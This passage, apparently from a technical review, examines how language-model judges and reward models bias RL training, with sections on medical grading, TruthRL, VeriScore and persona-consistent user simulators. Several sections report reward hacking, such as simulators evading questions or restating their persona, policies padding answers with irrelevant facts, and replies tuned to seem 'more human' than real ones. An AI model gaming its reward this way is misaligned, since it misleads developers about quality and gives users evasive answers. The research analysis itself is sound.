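The extra data cut the share of overturned verdicts by 48 percent for the judge with written verdicts and by 57 percent for the reward model, but accuracy on the original pairs fell by about one point. The effect on JudgeBench was mixed.

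The results for altered pairs give some reason for caution, because after the extra training both judges were more accurate when a biasing feature was present than when it was absent. The gap was larger for a Llama-3.1-8B reward model that also had a different training objective, with 83.7 percent accuracy when a feature was present and 77.2 percent when it was absent. A judge that had learned to ignore the features should do about equally well on both sets.

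The judges had probably learned to treat the features as signs of a bad answer. In most of the tests the feature appears on the worse answer, so doing this raises their scores. In training, it could lead them to penalize a policy for answers that are rightly confident or usefully formatted. Testing a judge with the feature on the better answer, as Lukassen and colleagues did with padding, would show whether it has learned this.

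### When the judge sees one answer at a time

GRPO needs a score for every answer in a group, and developers usually get it by showing the judge one answer at a time. This prevents position bias because there is no order, but length, formatting and confident wording can still influence the score. Zhou and colleagues tested seven reward models that score each answer separately. When they added formatting to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, the models lost 20 to 50 percent of their correct verdicts. The losses were 12 to 38 percent for length and 6 to 28 percent for confident wording.

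The effect of author labels also persists, since Chae and colleagues measured it on single selections. But it should do little harm under GRPO. All the answers in a group come from the same policy, so if a label adds 0.4 points to each, subtracting the group average removes those points. The same holds for a judge's general bias toward its own model family. Length, formatting and tone differ between answers in a group, so their effects remain in the advantages.

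Counting changed verdicts also understates how much a bias can change a numerical reward. For cues such as tone, order and citations, Lukassen and colleagues found that on about a fifth of the prompts, the typical decision model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10. If that probability serves as the reward, the bias changes the policy's reward even though the verdict stays the same.

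Ye and colleagues have the judge score all the answers in a group together so that it can compare them. On 50 role-play contexts with five replies each, this raised the correlation with human scores by 15 to 25 percent, depending on the judge. The gains for the trained policies were small. On CharacterEval, a role-play benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 3.36 with group scoring and 3.30 with ordinary GRPO, and a 14-billion-parameter one averaged 3.38 and 3.37. Scoring a group together also means that the judge reads the answers in some order, which makes position bias possible again.

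In single scoring, a fluent answer can earn a good mark with little support from its context. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested this with judges that grade answers to questions about images. The test replaced the image with a black rectangle and deleted the question, so the judge had no basis for a high grade. Gemini 3 Pro took away 99 percent of the points above the minimum, but GPT-5.1 took away only 20 percent. At GPT-5.1's rate, an answer that had scored 9 out of 10 would still get about 7.4. Nearly every judge cut the score sharply when given an unrelated question in place of the original.

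## Judges that get facts wrong: grading medical and scientific answers

A judge that isn't swayed by length, order or tone can still get facts wrong. In *evaluator hallucination*, the judge accepts a false claim, rejects a true one, or criticizes something the answer doesn't contain. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, also cites a case in which a judge built on GPT-4o changed matching problems instead of solving them as written.

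Training can turn a judge's factual errors into hallucinations by the policy, which are false statements in the answers users read. Suppose the policy hasn't learned the maximum dose of a drug. Three of its four answers amount to "I don't know," and the fourth gives a made-up figure. If the judge accepts the made-up figure and fails the other three answers, training makes the fourth answer more likely. When a judge rejects true claims, the policy learns to leave them out.

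Some judges accept false claims very often. *CLExEval* (2026) measured how often judges approved faulty clinical answers. GPT-4o-mini approved 15.5 percent of wrong diagnoses but 97 percent of faulty reasoning about which diagnoses to consider, perhaps because the reasoning read fluently. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct approved 81 percent of wrong diagnoses. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model tuned for medicine, approved every faulty answer on almost all the dimensions tested, so medical training doesn't guarantee a strict judge.

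A judge's instructions can cause it to wrongly reject claims. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on clinical notes, warns that a judge told to treat every unsupported statement as a hallucination will flag legitimate medical inferences. For example, it might reject "high blood pressure" in the notes of a patient who mentioned only taking pills for it.

Judges also disagree widely about what counts as a hallucination. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judges reviewed answers from an AI dental hygiene coach. Of the same 200 answers, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 21.5 percent for hallucination and Granite-4.2-30B 3.5 percent. Across two sets of answers, 32 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags were not confirmed by any other judge. Without expert labels, nobody can tell whether those flags were errors that the other judges missed or false positives.

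### Rubric rewards and the order of the critique

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested how the format of a judge's verdict affects both its accuracy and the policy it trains. Their judges apply a rubric written for each question, in which every criterion has a weight. The reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

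Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so marking one "met" means that the answer has the fault. For example, a question about chest pain might have criteria for telling the user to call an ambulance (+5), advising them not to drive (+3), listing warning signs (+2) and suggesting that they wait until morning (−4). An answer that meets only the first two earns 8/10, or 0.8. If the judge wrongly marks the last criterion as met too, the reward drops to 0.4. In a group of four answers that all deserve 0.8, this error gives the misgraded answer an advantage of −1.5 and each of the others +0.5.

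Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with eight answers per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. One set of runs used about 17,000 medical questions and another about 16,000 science questions. The researchers tested each trained policy on 500 held-out questions from its field. They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and the science policies on ResearchQA, which covers scholarly questions. Two policies, two judges and four tests make 16 settings.

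In the standard format, the judge writes a critique and then gives a true-or-false verdict, with a separate call for each criterion. Zhang and colleagues varied the verdict's scale, the critique's position, and the number of criteria per call, changing one feature at a time.

Putting the verdict before the critique gave the best policy in 12 of the 16 settings, counting ties. This order was best in all eight settings with the weaker judge, but in only four of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it, which can't happen when the verdict comes first.

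Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, a judge that writes no critique would do as well as one that writes its critique after the verdict, because it has nothing to anchor to. With the weaker judge, the average test score was 0.341 with the critique first, 0.349 with no critique and 0.359 with the verdict first. Removing the critique gave less than half the gain of moving it after the verdict. The rest may come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. With GPT-OSS-20B, the three averages were between 0.350 and 0.353, so the order hardly mattered.

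Results were mixed with a larger policy and judge, both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Verdict-first beat critique-first on three of four tests, by 0.001 to 0.009, but lost by 0.035 on the held-out medical questions. Verdict-first is easy to try, but most of the evidence for it comes from weak judges.

Judging all the criteria in one call saves money but usually lowers quality. It produced the better policy in only 6 of 16 settings and made the judge less accurate in 7 of 8 comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter judge became more lenient and gave more identical scores. On science questions with the Qwen3-1.7B policy, the share of groups in which all eight answers earned the same reward rose from 2.6 to 33.8 percent, and such groups give GRPO no learning signal.

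### When better judgments don't give better policies

Training with ratings from 0 to 10 produced a better policy than training with true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 settings, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. But GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with verdicts in all four comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties, so GRPO can learn from more pairs of answers, which may outweigh some loss of accuracy.

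The two accuracy figures are not quite comparable. A true-or-false verdict either matches the reference label or doesn't, while a rating loses credit for its distance from the average rating of three reference models. A judge that gives 7 where the reference is 9 loses a fifth of a point, even though both ratings might count as "true" in a true-or-false verdict. Part of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from the change in how accuracy is measured.

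Verdict-first judging usually trained better policies than critique-first judging, even though it raised the false-positive rate along with the true-positive rate. Having fewer ties, where every answer in a group gets the same reward, doesn't guarantee a better policy. When GPT-OSS-20B graded Qwen3-1.7B's answers to medical questions, 38.8 percent of groups were tied with bare verdicts and 6.2 percent with the critique first, but the two policies scored almost the same on both medical tests.

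All these results depend on judgments made by language models. The reference labels came from GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with true-or-false verdicts decided by majority vote, and no physician or scientist checked them. If all three models make the same error about a treatment, a judge that repeats it counts as accurate. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the finished policies, so a policy that learned the same error would not be penalized in the final test. The study shows which formats score well with a stronger model, but those formats may not make medical answers more accurate.

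### Checking graders against physicians

HealthBench's developers compared their grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments about whether an answer met a criterion, covering 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion. The grader reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against these judgments. Its agreement with physicians ranged from 55 to 75 percent, as did physicians' agreement with each other.

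*F1* combines precision, the share of a judge's "met" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for "not met", so both labels count equally (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). A judge that always answered "met" would agree with physicians on 77 percent of HealthBench's criteria, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

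The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that individual strictness explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in their labels, so replacing a few harsh or lenient labellers would barely reduce disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Developers can reduce some disagreement in a calibration set by supplying the missing details, but missing or ambiguous information explains only about 3 percent of the variation.

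*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) tested model graders on a Japanese adaptation of 79 HealthBench conversations. Two physicians graded the answers independently, and a physician-led review settled their disagreements. Nine grader configurations reached a balanced F1 of 0.795 to 0.851 against the 997 settled labels, while the two physicians' original labels reached 0.756 against each other. This doesn't show that the model graders outperform physicians, because the graders were compared with the settled labels and the physicians with each other.

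Measured agreement between a judge and experts can depend heavily on the choice of human reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports agreement of 66 to 96 percent across 13 studies. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time, but with the majority only 51 percent.

Reasoning before the verdict didn't help in the Japanese check. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.851 with its reasoning mode off and 0.820 or 0.825 with it on. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores differed by only 0.004. This fits the result on critique order, though both the models and the kind of reasoning differ.

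Even a judge that reads an answer correctly can give it the wrong reward if the rubric is wrong. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. One rubric gave 7 points for advice to stop a medication and deducted 10 for the same advice. A translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers in answers meant for Japan. None of 54 answers met that criterion, but 48 met the corrected version, which required Japan's number. Developers need experts to check the criteria as well as the judge's verdicts.

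### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

For questions with known answers, the reward can distinguish wrong answers from non-answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, and compares this with a binary reward that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer.

Suppose three answers in a group are wrong and the fourth is "I don't know". Under the binary reward, all four score −1 and the policy learns nothing. With three levels, "I don't know" scores 0 while the wrong answers still score −1, so it gets an advantage of +1.5. If two answers are correct, one is wrong and one is "I don't know", the group average is 0.25, so "I don't know" gets a negative advantage. In general, training favours "I don't know" when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group, and discourages it in the reverse case.

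Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages. The table gives percentages of answers on CRAG's test questions. The truthfulness score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Withheld | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Binary reward, scored by a judge | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
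| Three-level reward, scored by a judge | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |
| Three-level reward, scored by rules | 0.0 | 3.6 | 96.4 | −3.6 |

The binary reward produced more correct answers, but the policy almost stopped answering "I don't know". The three-level reward halved the share of wrong answers but lowered the share of correct ones by 3.7 points. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the use. The truthfulness score reflects one view of it, since it subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one.

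In the last row, a simple rule-based verifier replaced the judge, and the policy withheld nearly every answer and got almost none right. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's ability to take context into account. A rule-based verifier can reject a correct answer because of its wording. In one of their examples, the question is how many times Lizzo has won the Grammy for album of the year. The reference answer says that she has never won. The judge accepted the policy's answer of 0, which a strict text comparison would have rejected.

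When a verifier rejects many correct answers, a policy can earn more reward by withholding its answer. If a policy is right 70 percent of the time but the verifier accepts only 60 percent of its correct answers, it earns +1 on 42 percent of attempts and −1 on 58 percent, an average of −0.16. Saying "I don't know" earns 0, so it is the better choice. A judge that often rejects true answers would have the same effect.

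Grading is easier for TruthRL's judge than for a judge of open-ended answers, because its prompt includes a reference answer to be treated as correct. Two other judges scored the trained policy's truthfulness at 35.6 and 39.7, so the result doesn't depend on one model's grading. However, the method requires reference answers, which most conversations lack.

### Giving the judge evidence

When there is no reference answer, a developer can give the judge source material instead. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system under test retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give enough information to work out the cost, although one listed a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also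 saw the passages, it caught the error.

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims labeled by whether a source supports them. Giving the judges the source raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, to 0.775–0.795. Paying for a stronger judge helped much less, since the judges' prices differed by a factor of at least 10 but their accuracies differed by only about 0.02, with or without the source.

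A judge needs relevant evidence, but not much of it. In related tests, a judge given only the most relevant 11 percent of the source kept 98 percent of its ability to find errors. Giving it a plausible but wrong document of the same length as the source increased false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Judges can also misread good evidence. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary, a GPT-5.4 judge with access to analysis tools still missed errors, and it rejected valid claims because it misinterpreted the tools' output.

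Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built retrieved evidence into the reward itself. A program called VeriScore uses a language model to split an answer into separate factual claims, searches the web for each one, and has a language model decide whether the results support it. The full reward is

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

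where T is the number of claims and F the number with support. The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third general quality and relevance. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two count. An answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 40/51, or 0.78, on precision.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on six sets of factual questions. The table gives averages. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

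| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

With precision as the only reward, the answers became much more accurate, but GPT-4o rated them lower. The number of supported claims rose, although Chen and colleagues had expected short answers, since one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty. Some of the added facts had little to do with the question, so an answer could pass every check and leave the question mostly unanswered. In an early run, for example, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few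 details, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The relevance judge largely fixed this, although precision was 1.6 points lower than when precision alone was rewarded. The judge was only as strong as the original 8-billion-parameter model, but its task was easier than checking facts because it only had to compare two answers. The problem returned when the reward for detail was too large.

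Using evidence also makes scoring slow and compute-intensive. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the searches and checks in parallel, with 32 high-end GPUs for the checking model. They did no human validation, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. They also measured the final precision with VeriScore, in a slower version with different models, so part of the gain could come from claims that VeriScore wrongly accepts.

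## Simulated patients and students rewarded for staying in character

A judge needs a source to check a factual claim. When a policy plays a character, the character description in the policy's prompt can serve as that source, and the judge can check each line against it. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) turned this check into a reward for *user simulators*, language models that play the human side of a conversation so that developers can train or test a chatbot without recruiting people.

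User simulators often fall out of character. A model playing a depressed patient may turn cheerful after a few kind words from the therapist. In earlier work on training a model to teach, the simulated student was readily persuaded to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, which led to reward hacking. Abdulhai and colleagues trained policies for three roles: a patient in therapy, a student and a partner in casual chat. Another language model, which they did not train, played the therapist, the teacher or the other chat partner.

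### Three measures of consistency

The judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gives a verdict J of 1 for "consistent" or 0 for "inconsistent". If the policy speaks T lines and the judge has K questions about the persona, the three measures are

prompt-to-line = (1 / T) × sum over all lines t of J(persona, line t)

line-to-line = (1 / (T − 1)) × sum over lines t from 2 to T of the lowest J(line i, line t) for any earlier line i

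Q&A = (1 / (T × K)) × sum over all turns t and questions k of J(correct answer k, answer k after turn t)

For prompt-to-line consistency, the judge receives the persona and a single line, without the rest of the conversation. For line-to-line consistency, it receives the conversation but not the persona. For the Q&A measure, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions from the persona, and the policy answers them after each turn. The policy still has the persona in its prompt when it answers, so a high score may only mean that it can find the answers there.

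Suppose the persona is a widowed bus driver who sleeps badly and avoids company, and the policy speaks four lines.

| What the patient tells the therapist | Fits the persona | Lowest verdict against earlier lines |
|---|---|---|
| He wakes at three most nights | 1 | none |
| He was an only child and has nobody to ring | 1 | 1 |
| Colleagues invite him out, but he stays at home | 1 | 1 |
| His sister keeps telling him to get out more | 1 | 0 |

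The last line contradicts the second but not the persona, which does not mention siblings. Prompt-to-line consistency is therefore 4/4, or 1.0, while line-to-line consistency is 2/3, or 0.67. If none of the five questions is about siblings, the Q&A score can also be 1.0.

Conversely, if the patient claimed in all four lines to sleep soundly and love parties, he would score 0 on prompt-to-line and 1.0 on line-to-line. Abdulhai and colleagues saw a milder form of this in two of the three untrained models they tested. As dialogues grew longer, prompt-to-line scores fell and line-to-line scores rose, perhaps because the out-of-character lines agreed with each other.

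They used only prompt-to-line consistency as the reward, so the policy would earn full marks for inventing the sister.

### How well the judge matched people

Thirty people recruited online took part in a 75-question survey. Forty-five questions covered untrained models (five dialogues from each of three models in each role), and 30 covered the trained policies (ten per role). Raters saw the persona, the conversation so far and the line to be graded, and scored the line's consistency from 1 to 6. Scores of 4 or more counted as consistent. The table shows agreement as percentages.

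| Role | Judge and people, prompt-to-line | Judge and people, line-to-line | Judge and people, Q&A | Pairs of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 74.6 | 94.3 | 49.6 | 71.3 |
| Student | 90.0 | 89.8 | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Patient | 88.2 | 89.8 | 78.2 | 74.9 |

The judge agreed with people least on the Q&A measure in casual chat, where it did no better than chance. Its agreement on prompt-to-line consistency was also lowest in chat. Abdulhai and colleagues justify using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward partly by its match with human intuition, but line-to-line consistency matched people better on average. Their other reason, that prompt-to-line consistency takes less computation, still holds.

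The raters often disagreed with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa was between 0.21 and 0.26 for the three roles, and 0.50 for a separate set of Q&A judgments. Kappa between the judge and people ranged from 0.44 to 0.71. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the judge is substantially more reliable than human raters.

The published figures don't support such a strong conclusion. In the paper's text, average kappa is 0.400 for the judge and 0.063 for people, but in its tables the values are 0.552 and 0.303. For the Q&A measure in chat, the tables also list a kappa of 0.504 beside raw agreement of 49.6 percent. Kappa can't exceed raw agreement on the same labels, so the two columns must describe different comparisons.

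The meaning of the percentages also depends on whether they compare the judge with individual raters or with their majority. The paper refers to human consensus, which suggests the majority. If two raters agree 72 percent of the time and make independent errors, each would match the underlying label about 83 percent of the time. The judge's average for prompt-to-line is 84 percent, so if the comparison is with the majority, the judge did about as well as another human rater would.

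With only 15 untrained dialogues per role, even this is uncertain. A judge that matched people on 13 of 15 would have a confidence interval of about 62 to 96 percent for its agreement rate.

The sample dialogues that Abdulhai and colleagues print show some of the judge's errors. The published prompt tells the judge to answer YES if a line contradicts the persona and NO if it fits, but the judge sometimes gave the answer that contradicted its own explanation. In a student dialogue about Zeus, it described all five lines as fitting the student's learning style but answered YES for three, so the dialogue scored 0.4 instead of 1.0. In one about Napoleon, it called three of the five lines contradictory, yet the dialogue scored 1.0. A developer who read the explanations for a few dozen labelled lines would probably have noticed this and reworded the question.

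The judge also rejected lines that most readers would probably accept. One patient with severe imposter syndrome spoke of living on borrowed time, as if one wrong move would bring everything crashing down. The judge marked this as inconsistent because the persona attributes success to luck and does not mention a fear of catastrophic failure. Errors like this train a policy to add nothing to its persona description.

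### A reward at every turn

Abdulhai and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate dialogues by the three untrained models. They then trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method than GRPO that does not need a group of answers to compare. Instead, a second network, the critic, predicts future reward, and PPO makes lines more probable when they lead to more reward than predicted.

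Each line gets its own reward, so if the judge rejects only the third of four lines, training can single out that line. But adding up verdicts on isolated lines gives no credit for a conversation that is believable as a whole, such as one in which a patient slowly comes to trust the therapist.

The test used 40 new dialogues per role, each 10 to 60 lines long, with ten existing personas. KTO is an alternative to PPO that learns from recorded lines labelled as good or bad. The table gives prompt-to-line consistency.

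| Role | Untrained | Imitation only | Imitation, then KTO | Imitation, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The paper's headline claim is that the method "reduces inconsistency by over 55%", but it doesn't show how this figure was calculated. The closest match is the 58.5 percent rise in the chat partner's consistency score, from 0.619 to 0.981. Inconsistency, the share of lines that the judge rejected, fell by 95 percent for the chat partner, from 0.381 to 0.019, by 97 percent for the student and by 72 percent for the patient. By the judge's count, the claim is therefore true for every role and understates the reduction.

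Reinforcement learning added little in chat, where imitation alone had already reached 0.980. It clearly helped in the other two roles, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge on their project page. Imitation barely changed the student's score and lowered the patient's, while PPO raised both well above the untrained model's. The PPO-trained patient's score still fell as conversations got longer, from 0.953 at 10 lines to 0.877 at 60, but the untrained model's fell further, from 0.738 to 0.571.

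### Testing with the judge that gave the rewards

The same judge, answering the same question, produces both the training rewards and the scores after training. If that judge wrongly accepts some kind of line and the policy learns to produce it, both the reward and the test score rise.

In principle, a rising false-positive rate could account for the patient's whole gain. Suppose 60 percent of the patient's lines truly fit the persona both before and after training, and the judge accepts 95 percent of those. If its false-positive rate rises from 20 to 80 percent, the score rises from 0.65 to 0.89, close to the actual scores of 0.657 and 0.904, even though the simulation hasn't improved. Nothing suggests that the whole gain arose this way, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

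People did rate dialogues by the trained policies, ten for each role. Abdulhai and colleagues write that these ratings corroborate the gains, but they give no scores in the paper or on the project page. They also don't report line-to-line or Q&A scores after training, which would have been a partial check even if the same judge had produced them.

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used separate judges for training and testing. The training judge, Qwen3.5-397B, compared the policy's reply with the real user's and rated from 1 to 7 how much more human the policy's reply seemed. In early runs, policies learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. Wang and colleagues treated this as reward hacking and stopped giving extra reward for scores above 5.

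Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not the judge used in training, rated the finished policy as more humanlike than its rivals in both chat and Reddit discussions. The 360 human participants showed a weaker preference. In chat they picked its replies over the real user's 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a policy rewarded for similarity to the real reply. On Reddit the figures were 50 and 52 percent, with no detectable difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may be the less reliable judges here, and found that people had more difficulty with the Reddit comparisons. But Claude may share some biases with the judge used in training.

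### Consistent without being convincing

The judge checks whether a line contradicts the persona, which a policy can easily avoid. A patient who answers every question with "I suppose so" reveals nothing that could contradict the persona. A policy can also restate its persona in every line. In one sample chat, a social-work student brought up food and cultural understanding in all five of her lines, twice thanked her partner for his interest in her story, and scored 1.0.

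A simulated patient or student can also earn the reward by never changing. Real patients sometimes feel better and real students change their minds, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalize justified changes. They report no reward hacking by their trained policies. But a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the trained patient low marks for informativeness (35 percent) and adaptivity (40 percent), while the chat partner got 72 percent for both. Without marks for the untrained model, it isn't clear whether training caused the patient's low marks.

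*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. For each of ten personas, a questioning model asked the trained model 50 questions, most of which followed up on earlier answers, and then repeated the first ten. The same procedure with 63 people provided a baseline. The trained model avoided contradictions in 96 percent of its answers, slightly more than people did (94 percent). But only 20 percent of its answers were substantive, compared with 86 percent for people, and many had nothing to do with the question. When asked the same basic questions again, such as its year of birth, it gave a matching answer 14 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for people.

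A reward for not contradicting the persona could be expected to produce this result, since the judge never sees the question that a line is supposed to answer. That doesn't prove the reward was the cause, because Kim and colleagues did not test the model before training, and most of the systems they compared it with ran on a stronger model. Their questions, which press for names and exact details, are also unlike those in a therapy session.

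Kim and colleagues combine the two rates in a harmonic mean, which is low when either rate is low. The trained model scored 0.31 on this measure and people scored 0.90, so evasion no longer earns a high score.

They also criticize checks that compare two statements at a time. One simulated person named a spouse, later said someone of that name had died in 2004, and then gave a wedding date in 2018. The contradiction appears only when all three statements are combined. This objection applies to the line-to-line formula but less to Abdulhai and colleagues' implementation, because their judge reads the whole conversation before listing conflicting lines.

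Other later work separately measures qualities that a single consistency score misses. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) checks whether a simulator copies its instructions word for word, and scores naturalness separately from faithfulness to the task. *Eval4Sim* (2026) also separates the two and lists exaggerated traits among the known failures of simulated personas. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) argues that self-consistency checks confirm only surface facts, such as a name or occupation, and miss the deeper preferences that govern how someone reacts.

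Developers can test such measures by planting faults in the simulators and checking whether the scores fall. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* with ten faults, such as the wrong goal or a habit of approving broken work. Each of three published sets of measures missed four or five of the faults, and their combined scores were higher for simulators told to approve broken work than for normal ones. The same test would show whether a persona judge penalizes a simulated patient who only repeats his diagnosis.

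Persona consistency can also be one part of a hybrid reward. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated customers with GRPO, using program checks on the format and a rubric that covers fidelity to the persona, natural speech, reasoning and resistance to manipulation. They included resistance to manipulation because a simulated customer can stay in character and still give in to any sales pitch. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 92.3 for playing its role, against 85.2 for the untrained model with reasoning switched on, and 14.1 against 31.4 on a robustness measure where lower is better. Part of both gains may come from the supervised fine-tuning that preceded training with the hybrid reward.

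## Predicting the next line of a conversation: a judge checked on 50 samples

A persona judge can check whether a simulated patient's line fits his description, but not whether a real person would say it. Recorded conversations allow a closer check because they contain the line someone wrote next. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small policy to predict that line. They compared two rewards: a judge's score for how well the policy's line matched the real one, and the probability the policy assigned to the real one.

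The conversations came from DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 everyday two-person dialogues written by people. Cutting each dialogue after every turn produced 76,052 training examples, in which the policy reads the conversation so far and writes the next line. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and a second copy of the same model was the judge.

Training used GRPO with 16 candidate lines per conversation. The judge compared each candidate with the real line in two separate calls, one scoring semantic similarity (the same meaning and intent) and the other scoring whether the candidate kept all the relevant information. Each score ran from 0 to 1, and the reward was their sum. One pass over the examples would take about 2.4 million judgments, which helps explain why the judge was so small.

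### Choosing the criteria and the judge

Gandhi and colleagues began with four criteria drawn from the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation: intentionality, style, semantic similarity and information completeness. People annotated 50 samples from the training set, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the same samples.

Claude was the strongest judge. Its scores correlated with people's at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, even after extensive work on the prompt. The correlations were above 0.5 for similarity and completeness, so Gandhi and colleagues kept those two criteria and dropped the other two.

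Checking each criterion separately makes sense because Bavaresco (2025) found that the reliability of language-model judges varies substantially with the property they are judging and with whether a person or a model wrote the text.

But Claude cost too much to use in training, and its provider limited the number of requests. Gandhi and colleagues compared Qwen's scores with Claude's on 100 samples, found correlations above 0.5 on both remaining criteria, and trained with Qwen. They don't report how well Qwen's scores correlated with people's, although Qwen had scored the 50 samples that people annotated. Since they call Claude the strongest of the three, Qwen's scores presumably matched people's less closely than Claude's did.

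### Why two correlations of 0.5 are weak evidence

Fifty samples give only a rough estimate of a correlation. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation r to another scale:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On the z scale, the standard error is about 1 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of samples. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.549, and with 50 samples the standard error is 0.146. The 95 percent interval for z runs from 0.263 to 0.835, or correlations of 0.26 to 0.68. For the correlation of 0.34 on intentionality, the interval is 0.07 to 0.56. These intervals overlap so much that 50 samples are too few to firmly separate the criteria that Gandhi and colleagues kept from those they dropped. With 200 samples, the interval around 0.5 would narrow to 0.39 to 0.60.

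Using Claude as a go-between adds a second problem. Suppose Claude's scores depend partly on meaning, which people care about, and partly on length, which they don't. If Qwen's scores depend only on length, they can correlate at 0.5 with Claude's and not at all with people's. In general, if people's scores correlate with Claude's at a and Claude's correlate with Qwen's at b, the correlation between people and Qwen must lie between

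a × b − √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²)) and a × b + √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

When a and b are both 0.5, the limits are 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. If people and Qwen share nothing beyond what each shares with Claude, their correlation is 0.25. Their correlation is guaranteed to be positive only when a² + b² exceeds 1, for example when a and b are both above 0.71.

The extremes are unlikely, because both models scored the same two criteria. Still, the published figures don't establish that the training judge agreed with people at all. Comparing Qwen directly with the 50 human annotations would have measured that agreement, if only roughly, without any new labels.

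### What happened in training

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 for policies that answered directly and 1.8 for those that reasoned first. A score of 1.8 out of 2 is suspicious in itself, because the policy never sees the real line and hardly anyone could predict a stranger's next remark that closely. A developer could find a realistic maximum by asking a second person to continue the same conversations and scoring those lines with the same judge.

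The table shows how the policies did on two other measures.

| Training | Average log-probability of the real line | Wins against the real line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5 |
| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0 |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0 |
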